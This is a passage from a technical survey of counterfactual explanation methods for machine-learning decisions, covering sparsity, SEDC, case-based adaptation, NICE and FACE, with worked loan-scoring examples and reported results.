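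L1 can therefore lose its main advantage in practice. *A Sparsity Algorithm with Applications to Corporate Credit Rating* (2021) minimises an L1 distance by gradient descent to find changes that would improve a company's rating, but warns that the solution is "not necessarily sparse" and may not improve the rating either. *GradCFA* (2026), a method for neural networks that still uses the MAD-weighted distance, counts a feature as changed only if it moves by more than a tolerance that the user sets.

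The squared gap in the loss leads to larger changes than necessary when the target lies well beyond the threshold. If a lender approves anyone with a predicted repayment probability above 0.5, a search that aims for 1 will keep changing the application long after the decision has flipped. Mothilal and colleagues replace the squared gap with a *hinge loss*, which drops to zero once the score is past the threshold by a fixed margin, equivalent to a probability of about 0.73.

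### Features that barely vary and features that are not numbers

The MAD is zero whenever more than half of the records share the same value. This happens with missed payments if most customers have never missed one, and with practically every yes-or-no feature, including race in the law-school data. A feature's change can't be divided by zero, and replacing the zero with a tiny number makes the distance penalty too large for the search to change that feature.

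For yes-or-no features, Russell uses the standard deviation, multiplied by a constant to make it comparable with a MAD. The paper gives this constant as 1.48, but the formula printed beside it works out at 0.67. Using the smaller figure more than doubles the distance assigned to any change of category. Mothilal and colleagues instead assign a distance of 1 to any change of category, regardless of how common the categories are. They argue that how common a category is is weak evidence of how hard it is to move into, since a degree, for example, takes years to earn even where most people have one.

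Categories also cause the fractional values. Models usually receive a category as a row of switches, one for each option, with exactly one switch on. A search that treats the switches as ordinary numbers can turn on two at once, or half of one. The 2017 procedure tries every combination separately, which was easy with one yes-or-no feature but is impractical on the dataset that FICO, a credit-scoring company, released about people with home-equity credit. Many of the dataset's 23 features hold either a number or a special code. For example, "Months since most recent delinquency" can be 7, meaning seven months, or −7, meaning no delinquency. Russell estimates that the procedure would need about four million runs to cover the combinations.

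His alternative is a *mixed-integer programme*, an optimisation problem with linear rules in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Each feature has one switch for each code and one for "ordinary number", and exactly one of them must be on. The number can change only if its own switch is on. The programme requires the score to reach the right side of the boundary, so λ is no longer needed. Only the distance remains to be minimised, but it uses absolute values, which are not linear. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) describes the usual solution, which adds a variable for each change and requires it to be at least as large as the change in either direction. Minimising the sum of these variables reduces each one to the exact size of its change.

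Solvers for such problems find the best solution overall rather than just a local minimum, but Russell's method works only for models that add up weighted features. On the FICO data, it found that one rejected applicant would have received a favourable decision if the external risk estimate had been 72 instead of −9, the code for a missing record. The applicant would then know which record to get corrected. The method guarantees that the suggested values are allowed, but not that they make sense. Several of the other counterfactuals replace a valid figure with the code for a missing one.

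### When the nearest counterfactual is not the sparsest

Russell's output also shows that a counterfactual nearer in L1 distance can change more features than one farther away, even in a linear model. One applicant received eight counterfactuals, ordered from nearest to farthest. The first four change three features each. The fifth changes only one, the average age of the applicant's accounts, but raises it from 37 months to 352, or more than 29 years. The last three change six, eight and thirteen features. Russell says the later ones are not fit to give to applicants.

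The problem is worse with non-linear models, because the feature that at first raises the score most per unit of distance may not continue to do so. Suppose the second invented lender gives less weight to income above £40,000, so that each further £1,000 adds 0.02 to the score instead of 0.05. The applicant's first £10,000 of extra income still adds 0.5. After that, time in the job adds more per unit of distance, so the nearest counterfactual combines an income of £40,000 with five more years in the job, at a distance of 2.7. Changing only time in the job would take ten more years, at a distance of 3.3, so a search for the smallest L1 distance will not return this one-change counterfactual. With dozens of features whose effects level off at different points, the nearest counterfactual can easily change many of them.

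The obvious remedy is to minimise the number of changed features directly. Researchers call this number the L0 norm, although it is not strictly a norm. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) argues that people can often work on only a few things at a time, so a short list of changes may suit them better even if the total effort is greater. A later section covers experiments on whether people prefer short lists.

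A gradient-based search can't use the number of changed features, because that number stays flat while a feature moves and jumps when the feature returns to its original value. Mothilal and colleagues leave it out of their loss for this reason, and so does *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025). Trying every combination of features also quickly becomes impractical. Twenty features form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million combinations in all, and each combination needs its own search for the right values. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) describes the problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as the number of features grows.

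### Pruning a finished counterfactual

A common way round this is to find any nearby counterfactual first and then undo as many of its changes as possible. An early example is Growing Spheres, which Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, published in the same year as Wachter and colleagues' proposal. The method aims to minimise a counterfactual's L2 distance plus a penalty for every changed feature. Because this sum is hard to minimise in one go, the method deals with the distance first and then the penalty.

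Growing Spheres begins by generating thousands of random points in a small ball around the applicant. If the model gives any of them the other decision, the method halves the radius and tries again, until no point in the ball gets the other decision. It then searches one thin shell after another, moving outwards, until it finds a point that does. This search needs only the ability to run the model, without gradients or training data. Because a random point changes every feature, a feature-selection step then restores the original values one at a time, smallest change first, and runs the model after each. It stops when the decision flips back, and returns the last version that still had the desired decision.

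The second invented lender, with its original formula, shows the use and limits of this step. Suppose the random search returns an income of £46,000, five years in the job and debts of £12,000, which scores 0.06. The change in debt is the smallest when measured in MADs, so the method restores the original debt first. This raises the score to 0.10, because the extra debt was lowering it. Restoring the original years in the job would lower the score to −0.20, so the method stops with two changes. An income of £50,000 would have been enough on its own, but the method cannot find this solution because it can only undo changes, not enlarge the ones that remain. It also stops at the first failure, so if a small change is essential, larger changes that are not needed stay in.

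Laugel and colleagues tested the method on 11,893 news articles, using a model that predicts from 58 features whether an article will get more than 1,400 shares. For 80% of the articles, nine changes or fewer were enough to reverse the prediction, and none needed more than 17. The model predicted that an article about the White House recruiting programmers would be unpopular. Two changes reversed that prediction, more shares for the least popular article it linked to and more popular keywords. On images of handwritten eights and nines, the method changed at most 62 of 784 pixels, though one altered 9 still looked like a 9 to a human.

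These results depend heavily on the pruning. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) finds Growing Spheres among the sparser methods it compares and attributes this to the post-processing. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) ran the version in the CARLA software package, which changed every feature in every case, 23 on the FICO data and 20 on German Credit. The pruning step was therefore probably missing or had no effect.

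In DiCE, Mothilal and colleagues prune more cautiously. They restore a feature to its original value only if it is continuous and its change is below a threshold, which is never more than the feature's MAD. The resulting counterfactual has fewer changes and is closer to the original input.

A more recent approach prunes the counterfactuals produced by any method. Zhu and You (2026), in *xai-cola*, present a software library that does this using COLA, an algorithm from You, Bian and Cao (2024). COLA takes a group of refused applicants and finished counterfactuals, and matches them so that the total distance between applicants and counterfactuals is small. It then calculates Shapley values with the matched counterfactual as the reference point, so that each value reflects how much a change contributes to the new outcome. The user sets a maximum number of changes, and COLA favours those with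 the largest Shapley values and undoes the rest. The maximum applies to the whole group, so one applicant may still be given more changes than another.

You and colleagues report that COLA preserved the full effect of the original counterfactuals with 26% to 45% of their changes. On the FICO data, that still left nearly eight changes per person. Ordinary SHAP weights, calculated against the training data, never reached the full effect in their tests, which suggests that the reference point matters a great deal. Zhu and You measure smaller gains with the library. For neural networks, it removed 10.4% of the changes made by Wachter and colleagues' method on German Credit and 13.8% on COMPAS. The largest reduction, 45.3%, was for a method that moves whole groups of applicants at once.

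Pruning can shorten a list of changes, but it cannot show that no shorter or less demanding list exists. Exact methods can now show this for some non-linear models. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and Ferry, 2026) studies models that combine many decision trees. Such a model's prediction depends only on which side of certain thresholds each feature falls. Possible incomes therefore reduce to a finite number of intervals, as do the values of other features, and a solver can find the nearest counterfactual among the combinations of intervals. Khouna and colleagues see this as a matter of fairness as well as efficiency. Approximate methods may produce far larger changes than necessary, and their errors can fall unevenly, so that one applicant gets useful advice while another gets a needlessly demanding list.

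## Removing evidence instead of changing values: SEDC

SEDC starts with the original input and removes parts of it until the decision flips, whereas pruning starts with a finished counterfactual. Martens and Provost designed SEDC for document classifiers, and their main example comes from online advertising. Companies don't want their ads to appear next to pornography or hate speech, so software checks each web page before placing an ad there. It makes billions of these decisions a day, each in a few hundredths of a second.

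Several groups need to know why the software blocked a page. Managers have to approve the classifier before it is used, and they worry that it will block many harmless pages. Staff who deal with customers have to explain individual decisions to them. Developers need to find the cause of a mistake before they can correct it.

Document classifiers are hard to explain because they have so many features. They typically treat every word in their vocabulary as a feature, and the vocabulary in this case had 73,730 words. Even a linear model, which only adds up one weight per word, is unreadable at this size. Martens and Provost found that a list of the words with the highest weights would need more than 700 entries to include "porn" and more than 10,000 to include "xxx". They also tried to summarise the model as a decision tree, but a tree with 327 nodes still classified 13% of pages differently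 from the model.

### A minimal set of words

Martens and Provost define an explanation as a set of words in a document such that removing all of them changes the document's class, but removing only some of them does not. For one web page, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" makes sense here because many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

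Removing a word means deleting every occurrence of it, which sets its feature to zero. The page without the six words is the counterfactual. An explanation's size is the number of different words in it, so sparsity is part of the search's objective, whereas Wachter and colleagues get it indirectly, through the L1 distance.

A set is "minimal" if every word in it is needed, even if a smaller explanation exists. For example, another page in the same data had one explanation with four words and two with six.

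The definition is meant for explaining why a document belongs to a class of interest, such as "adult". A page gets the default class, "not adult", when there is too little evidence that it is adult. Martens and Provost regard explaining why a page is *not* in the class of interest as a very different problem. Often the only answer is that the page has none of the many combinations of words that would have put it there.

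### The search, step by step

Testing every combination of words is out of the question, since a page with 100 different words has about 250 quadrillion groups of fifteen. SEDC, short for "Search for Explanations for Document Classification", tests only the most promising groups. It needs a classifier that gives a score as well as a class, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the whole document and note the class and the score.
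2. Remove each word on its own and run the classifier again. If the class changes, record the word as an explanation. If not, put it on a list with the new score.
3. Take from the list the set of words whose removal lowers the score the most.
4. Form every set that adds one more word from the document to it, and discard any that contains an explanation already found.
5. Run the classifier without each of the remaining sets. Record those that change the class as explanations and put the others on the list.
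6. Go back to step 3, up to 30 times.

Step 3 makes this a *best-first* search, which can return to a shorter set if that now looks more promising. Step 4 is the pruning. If removing "hate" and "furious" is enough, there is no point in testing "hate", "furious" and "never". (The pseudocode printed in 2014 does not take a set off the list in step 3, so a literal implementation could keep choosing the same one. A later version for images adds the deletion.)

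With a linear model, finding a 15-word explanation for a page with 100 different words takes about 1,400 runs of the classifier. The number of runs depends on the length of the page and of the explanation, but not on the size of the vocabulary. With a non-linear model, the search may have to backtrack, and in the worst case the number of runs grows exponentially.

### Why it finds a smallest set for linear models

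Suppose a linear classifier starts from −1.5, adds a weight for each word on the page, and labels the page "adult" if the score is above 0. A page contains the words "adult" (weight 0.9), "erotic" (0.8), "enter" (0.5) and "welcome" (0.3), so its score is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0.

| Words removed | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | adult |
| adult | 0.1 | adult |
| erotic | 0.2 | adult |
| enter | 0.5 | adult |
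| welcome | 0.7 | adult |
| adult, erotic | −0.7 | not adult |
| adult, enter | −0.4 | not adult |
| adult, welcome | −0.2 | not adult |

Removing any single word does not change the class. Removing "adult" lowers the score the most, so SEDC combines it with each of the other words, and all three pairs change the class. If the search continues, it also finds "erotic" with "enter" and "erotic" with "welcome". The only pair that does not change the class is "enter" with "welcome", which leaves a score of 0.2.

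Martens and Provost prove that SEDC always finds a smallest explanation for a linear model of this kind, if one exists. Removing a word lowers the score by that word's weight, whatever else is missing, so SEDC removes words in order of weight, starting with the largest. Suppose the class first changes when *k* words have been removed. Removing the *k* − 1 words with the largest weights did not change the class, and removing any other *k* − 1 words would lower the score by the same amount or less, so no set of that size is enough. In the example, *k* is 2. One word is not enough because the largest weight is 0.9 and the score has to fall by 1.0.

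The proof also covers features that count how often a word occurs, because one can multiply each word's weight by its count and use the product as the weight. It does not extend to non-linear models or to systems that choose among several classes by comparing linear models.

### How the search can miss a smaller set

In a non-linear model, the effect of removing a word can depend on which other words are still there. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 if a page contains the corresponding word and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that

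score = max(*a*, *b*) + 0.3*c* − 0.5

The first term is 1 as long as the page contains *a* or *b*. A page with all three words scores 0.8. Removing only *a* or only *b* does not change the score, because the other word keeps the first term at 1. Removing *c* lowers the score to 0.5, so SEDC builds on that removal. Removing *a* or *b* as well leaves the score at 0.5, which is still the lowest on the list, so SEDC extends one of these pairs and removes all three words, giving a score of −0.5. Removing just *a* and *b* would have been enough, since it gives a score of −0.2, but SEDC did not test that pair because removing either word alone did not lower the score.

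For non-linear models, Martens and Provost therefore check whether removing only part of the set would also change the class. Here the check would drop *c*. In their experiments it never found anything to drop. The check cannot find a smaller explanation that uses words outside the set, so they also tried replacing two words in an explanation with one new word, three with two, and so on. This shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations, by one word each, and took up to two hours per explanation. They left this replacement step out of the reported results.

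### Web pages and news stories

The main study used 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content. Martens and Provost trained two support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on 90% of the pages. The linear one classified 96.2% of the remaining pages correctly and the non-linear one 93.3%. The researchers then ran SEDC on pages that the classifiers had labelled as adult, limiting each explanation to 30 words.

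For the linear model, SEDC explained 84% of the pages. The smallest explanation averaged 15.1 words, and SEDC took three or four seconds to find the first one. For the non-linear model, it explained 82% of the pages, with an average of 11.1 words, but took almost three minutes, mainly because each run of that classifier took much longer. The pages without an explanation had too much evidence for their classification. On one, that evidence was spread over so many words, each contributing only weakly, that any explanation needed at least 40.

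SEDC did better on the pages that the linear model had wrongly labelled as adult, which are the ones people are most likely to ask about. It explained 90.3% of them, using 9.2 words on average, compared with 76.0% and 15.3 words for pages correctly labelled as adult. The model would not have labelled one harmless page as adult if it had not contained the words "searches" and "airline". For other supposed mistakes, the words in the explanation made it clear that the page did contain adult content and that a person had labelled it wrongly.

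The explanations also varied widely, so a single list of important words works badly. The explanations for 100 pages used 810 different words, some of them Spanish. Even the 2,000 words with the highest weights did not contain a complete explanation for half the pages.

In the other study, Martens and Provost used 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of about 20,000 posts with a vocabulary of 26,214 words. They trained classifiers to recognise seven broad topics and allowed at most ten words per explanation. The explanations were much shorter than for the web pages:

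| | Linear model | Non-linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Posts explained, by topic | 89–98% | 82–97% |
| Average words in the smallest explanation | 1.8–3.1 | 1.8–3.3 |
| Average time to the first explanation | 0.02–0.08 seconds | 0.14–1.30 seconds |

With a limit of 30 words, SEDC explained every post. The classifier had put one post about organ donation, from a medical newsgroup, in the category that includes atheism because the post contained the word "atheist".

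These studies show that SEDC produces fairly short lists in a reasonable time. They don't show how much the lists help people, which Martens and Provost say they did not study rigorously. A list of 15 words that includes "enter" and "site" may mean more to a developer than to a customer.

### LIME-C and SHAP-C

LIME and SHAP give every word a weight but do not show how many of the top words matter. In *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) turned the weights into counterfactual explanations by removing the word with the highest weight, then the next, until the class changed. They called these methods LIME-C and SHAP-C. Both use 5,000 altered copies of the input to fix the order of removal at the start, whereas SEDC measures the effect of each removal again at every step.

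Ramon and colleagues compared the three methods on 13 datasets. Three contain text, and ten record behaviour, such as the films people watched or the pages they liked on Facebook. Behavioural data resemble documents in that each person has only a few of the thousands of possible items. For example, if a model predicts that a user called Sam is male, the explanation might be that it would not have done so without *Die Hard*, *Taxi Driver* and *Mission Impossible* in his viewing history.

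They left out Wachter and colleagues' method because it cannot handle large numbers of yes-or-no features. (The MAD of nearly every such feature is zero.)

The table shows the share of cases for which each method found an explanation of at most 30 items.

| | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models, average | 99.3% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Non-linear models, average | 88.7% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
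| Non-linear model, Facebook | 70.3% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Non-linear model, fraud detection | 100% | 100% | 75.0% |

SEDC's poor result on Facebook data has the same cause as its failure in the example with *a*, *b* and *c*. In some non-linear models, no single removal affects the score, so SEDC must pick an item at random and build on it. Ramon and colleagues stopped the search after extending 50 sets, which was sometimes too early to recover from a bad start. LIME-C avoids this problem because LIME removes many items at once when it generates altered copies. SHAP-C's difficulty with the fraud data disappeared when the researchers raised the number of copies to 7,000.

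When all three methods found an explanation, the sizes were similar, with medians between 1 and 4.5 items. On data from a dating site with a linear model, each method typically needed three items, whereas removing items at random took 30. SEDC had or tied for the lowest median time in 25 of the 26 combinations of dataset and model, but it was slow on cases that needed many removals. LIME-C took about the same time on easy and hard cases. Martens and Provost co-wrote this comparison, so its finding that LIME-C explains more decisions by non-linear models is unlikely to reflect bias towards their own method, SEDC.

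With the non-linear model for Flickr, a photo-sharing site, all three methods explained the same 28.7% of cases. These records have only about three items each, so a search can easily try every combination. Removing items probably could not explain most of the other cases, because the model would have made the same prediction with no items at all.

### Removing parts of an image

In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, Vermeire and Martens (2020) apply SEDC to images by removing segments of similar pixels instead of words. The method searches for a small set of segments whose removal changes the predicted class. In one example, a classifier correctly identified a chihuahua, but classified the dog as a French bulldog after SEDC replaced two of the image's 37 segments, both near the nose, with the image's average colour.

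Vermeire and Martens compared SEDC with LIME and SHAP on 100 pictures of cats, running each method ten times per picture. They removed as many of LIME's and SHAP's top segments as SEDC had needed to change the class. Removing LIME's segments changed the class in 48.7% of cases and removing SHAP's in 61.9%, which shows that the segments with the highest weights are often not the ones that would change the decision. Removing SEDC's segments always changed the class, but only because SEDC keeps searching until the class changes, so the comparison does not show that SEDC is better at finding important segments in general.

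SEDC was also faster, at 2.8 seconds per picture against 26 for LIME and 35 for SHAP. It gave the same explanation every time, whereas LIME and SHAP rely on random samples, so their top segments varied from run to run. SEDC's explanations were nearly always minimal. Vermeire and Martens could shorten only two of the 100, and for two others the check took too long to finish.

An image classifier may have a thousand classes instead of just "adult" and "not adult", so a variant called SEDC-T lets the user choose which other class the image should end up in. This helps developers find out why the classifier did not give the correct answer. On 2,121 misclassified images, SEDC-T found a set of segments whose removal led to the correct class in 86% of cases within 15 seconds. In one image, the classifier had mistaken a beacon for a missile because the clouds behind it looked like an exhaust plume.

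The results depend on what replaces a removed segment, as Mittelstadt and colleagues noted about LIME. Blurring, for example, removes detail but keeps outlines, so Vermeire and Martens expect it to work poorly where shape determines the class.

### Removing parts of a prompt

In the most recent extension, *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), Goethals, Provost and Sedoc ask which parts of a prompt cause a language model to produce text with a certain property, such as toxicity or a political slant. A separate classifier checks the output for the property. Because the same prompt can produce different text each time, they run it repeatedly and use the classifier's average score or the share of outputs that have the property.

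In their simplest example, they asked GPT-2, an early language model, 100 times for a "horrible short story about a dog". The stories were negative on average. When they removed "horrible" from the prompt, the stories were positive on average, although many were still negative. A user who wanted hardly any negative stories would need a different explanation, and there might not be one.

The search replaces words with underscores so that the model's input shows that something is missing. It tests all single words first, then larger sets in order of size. Martens and Provost considered such a complete search practical only for very short texts, but many prompts are short enough. In the earlier example, this search would have found *a* and *b* before reaching all three words.

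Goethals and colleagues applied the method to news headlines that led two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, to write mostly right-leaning articles. Masking one word was usually enough to bring the share of right-leaning articles below half. However, they generated only ten articles per masked version. If a headline produces right-leaning articles 60% of the time, and masking a word makes no difference, fewer than five of the ten articles will still lean right in about one test in six. In a ten-word headline, one or two words could look like explanations by chance. For toxicity, which is much rarer, they used 100 outputs per version.

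### What removal cannot tell a refused applicant

The later versions partly answer Wachter and colleagues' objection about continuous quantities. They handle pixel values, which are continuous, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues apply the approach to structured data such as loan applications. Goethals and colleagues quote one such explanation, that an applicant would have got the loan if the amount had been $16,000 lower. But someone has to choose the replacement values, or a rule for setting them, in advance, and SEDC only finds which features to replace.

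Wachter and colleagues also objected that SEDC does not easily extend to adding words to a document, and this objection still holds. SEDC can reverse a decision in either direction, but only by removing words. Martens and Provost used it on 46 adult pages that their classifier had missed, and for each page it found words that the classifier had treated as evidence that the page was not adult. On one page they were "watch" and "bikini". A developer can use these words to decide which weights to examine, but SEDC cannot identify a word whose absence caused the classifier to miss the page.

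As with LIME, removal suits words better than features such as income, for which zero does not mean "missing". The invented bank's refused applicant scored 70 and needed 100. Setting her debts to zero raises her score to 90, while setting her income or age to zero lowers it, so no combination of removals gets her the loan and SEDC finds no explanation. Suppose the bank instead replaces "removed" values with those of its average customer, who earns £38,000, owes £6,000 and is 42. Changing her income and age brings her score to 98, and only changing all three features gets her the loan, with a score of 103. SEDC's explanation would be that she would have got the loan if she had been the average customer, because it tests only the average values and not, for example, an income of £45,000.

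Martens and Provost intend their explanations for the people who run a classifier and their business customers. They explicitly exclude systems in which every possible decision must be understandable in advance, and give credit scoring as an example.

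## Adapting real past cases: the case-based method of Keane and Smyth

For features such as income, someone must choose SEDC's replacement values in advance. Keane and Smyth take them from the records of real cases that received the other decision. Their method is a form of *case-based reasoning* (CBR), which solves a new problem by finding a similar past one and adapting its solution. They intend it to work alongside an opaque model, such as a neural network, that makes the decisions. The case-based system searches past cases for material to explain those decisions.

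Most methods available in 2020 altered the inputs without using past cases, which Keane and Smyth call "blind" perturbation. They complain that it can generate far too many counterfactuals, such as one for every extra $10 of salary, often changes too many features, and can produce impossible cases. They accept that minimising the distance, as Wachter and colleagues do, solves the first problem, but they cite tests in which many of the resulting counterfactuals still changed more than four features.

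### Two changes at most

Keane and Smyth call a counterfactual "good" if it differs from the original case in one or two features, and "bad" if it differs in more. They take this limit from psychological research on how people learn categories and say that it needs more testing with users.

Their example is an app that predicts whether someone at a party is over the alcohol limit for driving. A man has drunk six units in an hour on an empty stomach, and the app predicts that he is over the limit. It could explain this with either of two past cases in which the person was under the limit:

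| | The man at the party | "Good" counterfactual | "Bad" counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Time since starting to drink | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Sex | male | male | female |
| Stomach | empty | empty | full |
| Units of alcohol | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Prediction | over | under | under |

From the good counterfactual, he learns that he could be under the limit if he stopped drinking for half an hour. The bad one differs from his case in four features, so he cannot tell which of them matter. Two of the four changes are a different sex and half a unit *more* alcohol.

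The rule is based only on the number of features that differ. The approved 33-year-old bank customer from the first section differs from the refused applicant in income and age, so she would count as a good counterfactual, even though the applicant cannot change her own age.

### How rare good counterfactuals are

The simplest case-based approach would be to show people a good counterfactual from past cases. To find out how often one exists, Keane and Smyth took 20 datasets that CBR researchers often use, compared every pair of cases from different classes, and counted the features in which they differed. Fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features in every dataset except the blood-alcohol data, where 1.5% did. In 15 of the datasets, more than 99% of the pairs differed in at least five features. The count treated any inexact match as a difference, so incomes of £30,000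 and £30,001 would count as different.

Keane and Smyth conclude that good counterfactuals are rare, but a small share of good pairs does not show how many cases lack a good counterfactual, because each case needs only one among thousands of candidates. The blood-alcohol data contain 9,291 cases and about 19 million pairs. If 1.5% of those pairs are good, each case has about 60 good counterfactuals on average, although a few cases may account for most of them.

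The share of cases with at least one good counterfactual is more informative. Keane and Smyth report it for some datasets, using a *matching tolerance* that treats two values as equal if they are close enough, for example within 1% of each other. With a tolerance of 0.02, just over 20% of the cases in Abalone, a dataset about shellfish, had a good counterfactual. The share was 4% for a dataset on liver disorders, with a tolerance of 0.025, and 6% for a dataset of 6,400 wines. Good counterfactuals are therefore scarce by this measure too, and most cases would get no explanation from the records alone.

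### Copying the pattern of a similar pair

The method uses the few good pairs as templates for everyone else. It works as follows:

1. Find every pair of past cases that received different decisions and differ in at most two features, allowing for the tolerance. Store each pair as an *explanation case*, which consists of a case and its good counterfactual. Each pair is stored in both directions, because either member could be the one to explain.
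2. For a new case, retrieve the explanation case whose first member is most similar to it.
3. Build a candidate counterfactual. For the features that differ within the stored pair, copy the values of the pair's second member. For all the others, keep the new case's own values.
4. Run the model on the candidate. If the decision changes, the candidate is a good counterfactual.
5. If it does not, keep the same one or two features but try other values for them. Take these from past cases that belong to the same class as the pair's second member, starting with the one most similar to the new case. Stop when the decision changes, or give up when no cases are left.

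The invented bank scores applicants as 2 × income − 2.5 × debts + age, with money in thousands of pounds, and lends at 100 or more. Suppose a second applicant, aged 28, earns £32,000 and owes £11,000. No approved customer has the same income, debts or age, so the records contain no good counterfactual for her. The most similar explanation case pairs two customers aged 31, one refused and one approved, who differ in income and debts.

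| | Income | Debts | Age | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New applicant | £32,000 | £11,000 | 28 | 64.5 | refuse |
| Stored case | £33,000 | £12,000 | 31 | 67 | refuse |
| Its good counterfactual | £42,000 | £6,000 | 31 | 100 | grant |
| Candidate from the stored pair | £42,000 | £6,000 | 28 | 97 | refuse |
| Candidate from a customer aged 33 | £44,000 | £8,000 | 28 | 96 | refuse |
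| Candidate from a customer aged 34 | £47,000 | £7,000 | 28 | 104.5 | grant |

The first candidate fails because the approved customer only just reached the threshold and was three years older than the applicant. The method then tries the income and debts of other approved customers. The third candidate succeeds, so the bank can tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned £47,000 and owed £7,000.

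With debts of £7,000, an income of £44,750 would have been enough. The method overstates the income needed because it tests only values that some approved customer had, whereas Wachter and colleagues' search can stop close to the threshold. It also never tests changing only the income, which would have had to rise to £49,750. Keane and Smyth suggest trying other past cases even when the first candidate succeeds, because another may give a closer counterfactual.

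### Coverage and distance on five datasets

Keane and Smyth tested the method on five datasets. In each of ten rounds, they set aside 10% of the cases, built explanation cases from the rest, and tried to explain the cases they had set aside. They measured *explanation coverage*, the share of cases that receive a good counterfactual, and the distance between each case and its counterfactual. The table shows averages over the five datasets, with distances relative to those between the good pairs already in the data.

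| | Coverage | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Good counterfactuals already in the data | about 11% | 1 |
| After copying from the nearest pair | just over 40% | about 1.2 |
| After trying other past cases as well | just under 94% | about 1.1 |

On the wine data, coverage rose from 6% to almost 90% with only 559 explanation cases. Distances were largest on the liver data, where copying from the nearest pair produced counterfactuals 55% farther away than the existing ones. When both steps produced a counterfactual and the researchers kept the closer one, the average distance was below 1 on all five datasets.

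These distances are better than they look, because the baseline covers only the few cases that already had a close partner, while the other rows include many that did not. However, Keane and Smyth used distance as a stand-in for usefulness and did not show the explanations to anyone. They also did not measure how closely the new combinations of values resembled real cases, although plausibility was one of their main arguments for the method.

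Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, tested their own version of the method on 40 datasets. This version found a counterfactual for 62.7% of cases with a neural network and 48.3% with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Both figures are far below the 94% average on the original five datasets, so that average may not hold for other data. The method also had the worst average rank of ten algorithms on their main measure of plausibility, partly because they gave an algorithm the lowest rank whenever it found no counterfactual, so its low coverage counted against it twice. Another caveat is that they were comparing it with a method of their own.

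### Using more pairs, or one whole neighbour

The 2020 method relies on a single explanation case, which determines the features the method can change. If no values of those features reverse the decision, the method fails, even if another explanation case would have worked. Smyth and Keane's *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) therefore uses several of the nearest explanation cases, which may differ in the features they allow it to change. The applicant might then receive one counterfactual about income and debts and another about income alone. More candidates also make it more likely that at least one reverses the decision.

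When there are more than two classes, however, the 2021 version is stricter. It accepts a candidate only if the model assigns it to the same class as the stored counterfactual it came from, whereas the 2020 version accepted any change of class.

Brughmans and colleagues' method, NICE, needs no stored pairs. It finds the nearest unlike neighbour that the model classifies correctly and copies its values into the new case one feature at a time. At each step it tries every remaining feature and keeps the change that moves the score most, either in total or relative to the distance added or the change in plausibility. It stops when the decision flips. NICE always finds a counterfactual, because copying every feature would produce the neighbour itself.

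The same guarantee means that NICE may need many changes. Suppose the new applicant's nearest unlike neighbour is the approved customer aged 31. Copying that customer's income raises the score to 84.5, and copying the debts too raises it to 97. NICE then has to copy the age as well, and the applicant learns only that she would have got the loan if her record had been identical to another customer's. In the test on 40 datasets, the version of NICE designed for sparsity still had the best average rank for making few changes. The case-based method ranked in the middle or lower half, since its limit of two changes did not help in the many cases where it found no counterfactual.

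*How close is too close?* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2022) also starts from the nearest unlike neighbour. Its method, DisCERN, uses feature weights such as those from LIME or SHAP, partly to bring the neighbour closer to the original case. This reduces the total change but can increase the number of features that change.

Recent work often uses the nearest neighbour without adapting it. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) takes the nearest training case with a different recorded label, on the grounds that a real case is always realistic. But if the model misclassifies that case, it may not be a counterfactual, which is why NICE also checks the model's prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes NICE as an improvement on the plain neighbour and notes that users can choose between fewer changes, a shorter distance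 and greater plausibility.

### FACE and the path through dense data

A realistic counterfactual can still be out of reach. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double her salary. Many people earn that much, but she may have to gain new skills first. *FACE* looks for a counterfactual that lies among many real cases and that the person can reach in small steps through well-populated parts of the data.

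They also argue that a counterfactual in a sparsely populated region can harm the person who follows it. Models tend to be less reliable where they were trained on few cases, especially near the decision boundary. An applicant who makes the suggested changes may get the loan and then default.

FACE links training cases that are close together. The length of a link is the distance between the two cases multiplied by a penalty that grows as the data between them become sparser. In the experiments, the penalty was the negative logarithm of the density. A link between cases a distance of 1 apart therefore has length 0.7 where the density is 0.5 and 4.6 where it is 0.01, so five such links through the dense region are shorter in total than one through the sparse region.

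The user then removes links that represent impossible changes, such as becoming younger, or changes that the person rejects, such as getting divorced. The possible destinations are training cases that the model puts in the desired class with enough confidence and that have enough other cases around them. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path to one of them. If there is no path, FACE returns nothing, and the user can relax the conditions and try again.

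Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE only on artificial data and on images of handwritten digits, where the path led from a 0 through other zeros to an 8. Later comparisons have used data about people. In *RecourseBench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) ran FACE on up to 50 unfavourable decisions per dataset. The table shows its results on a credit dataset next to those of Wachter and colleagues' method. The last column gives the average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest training cases.

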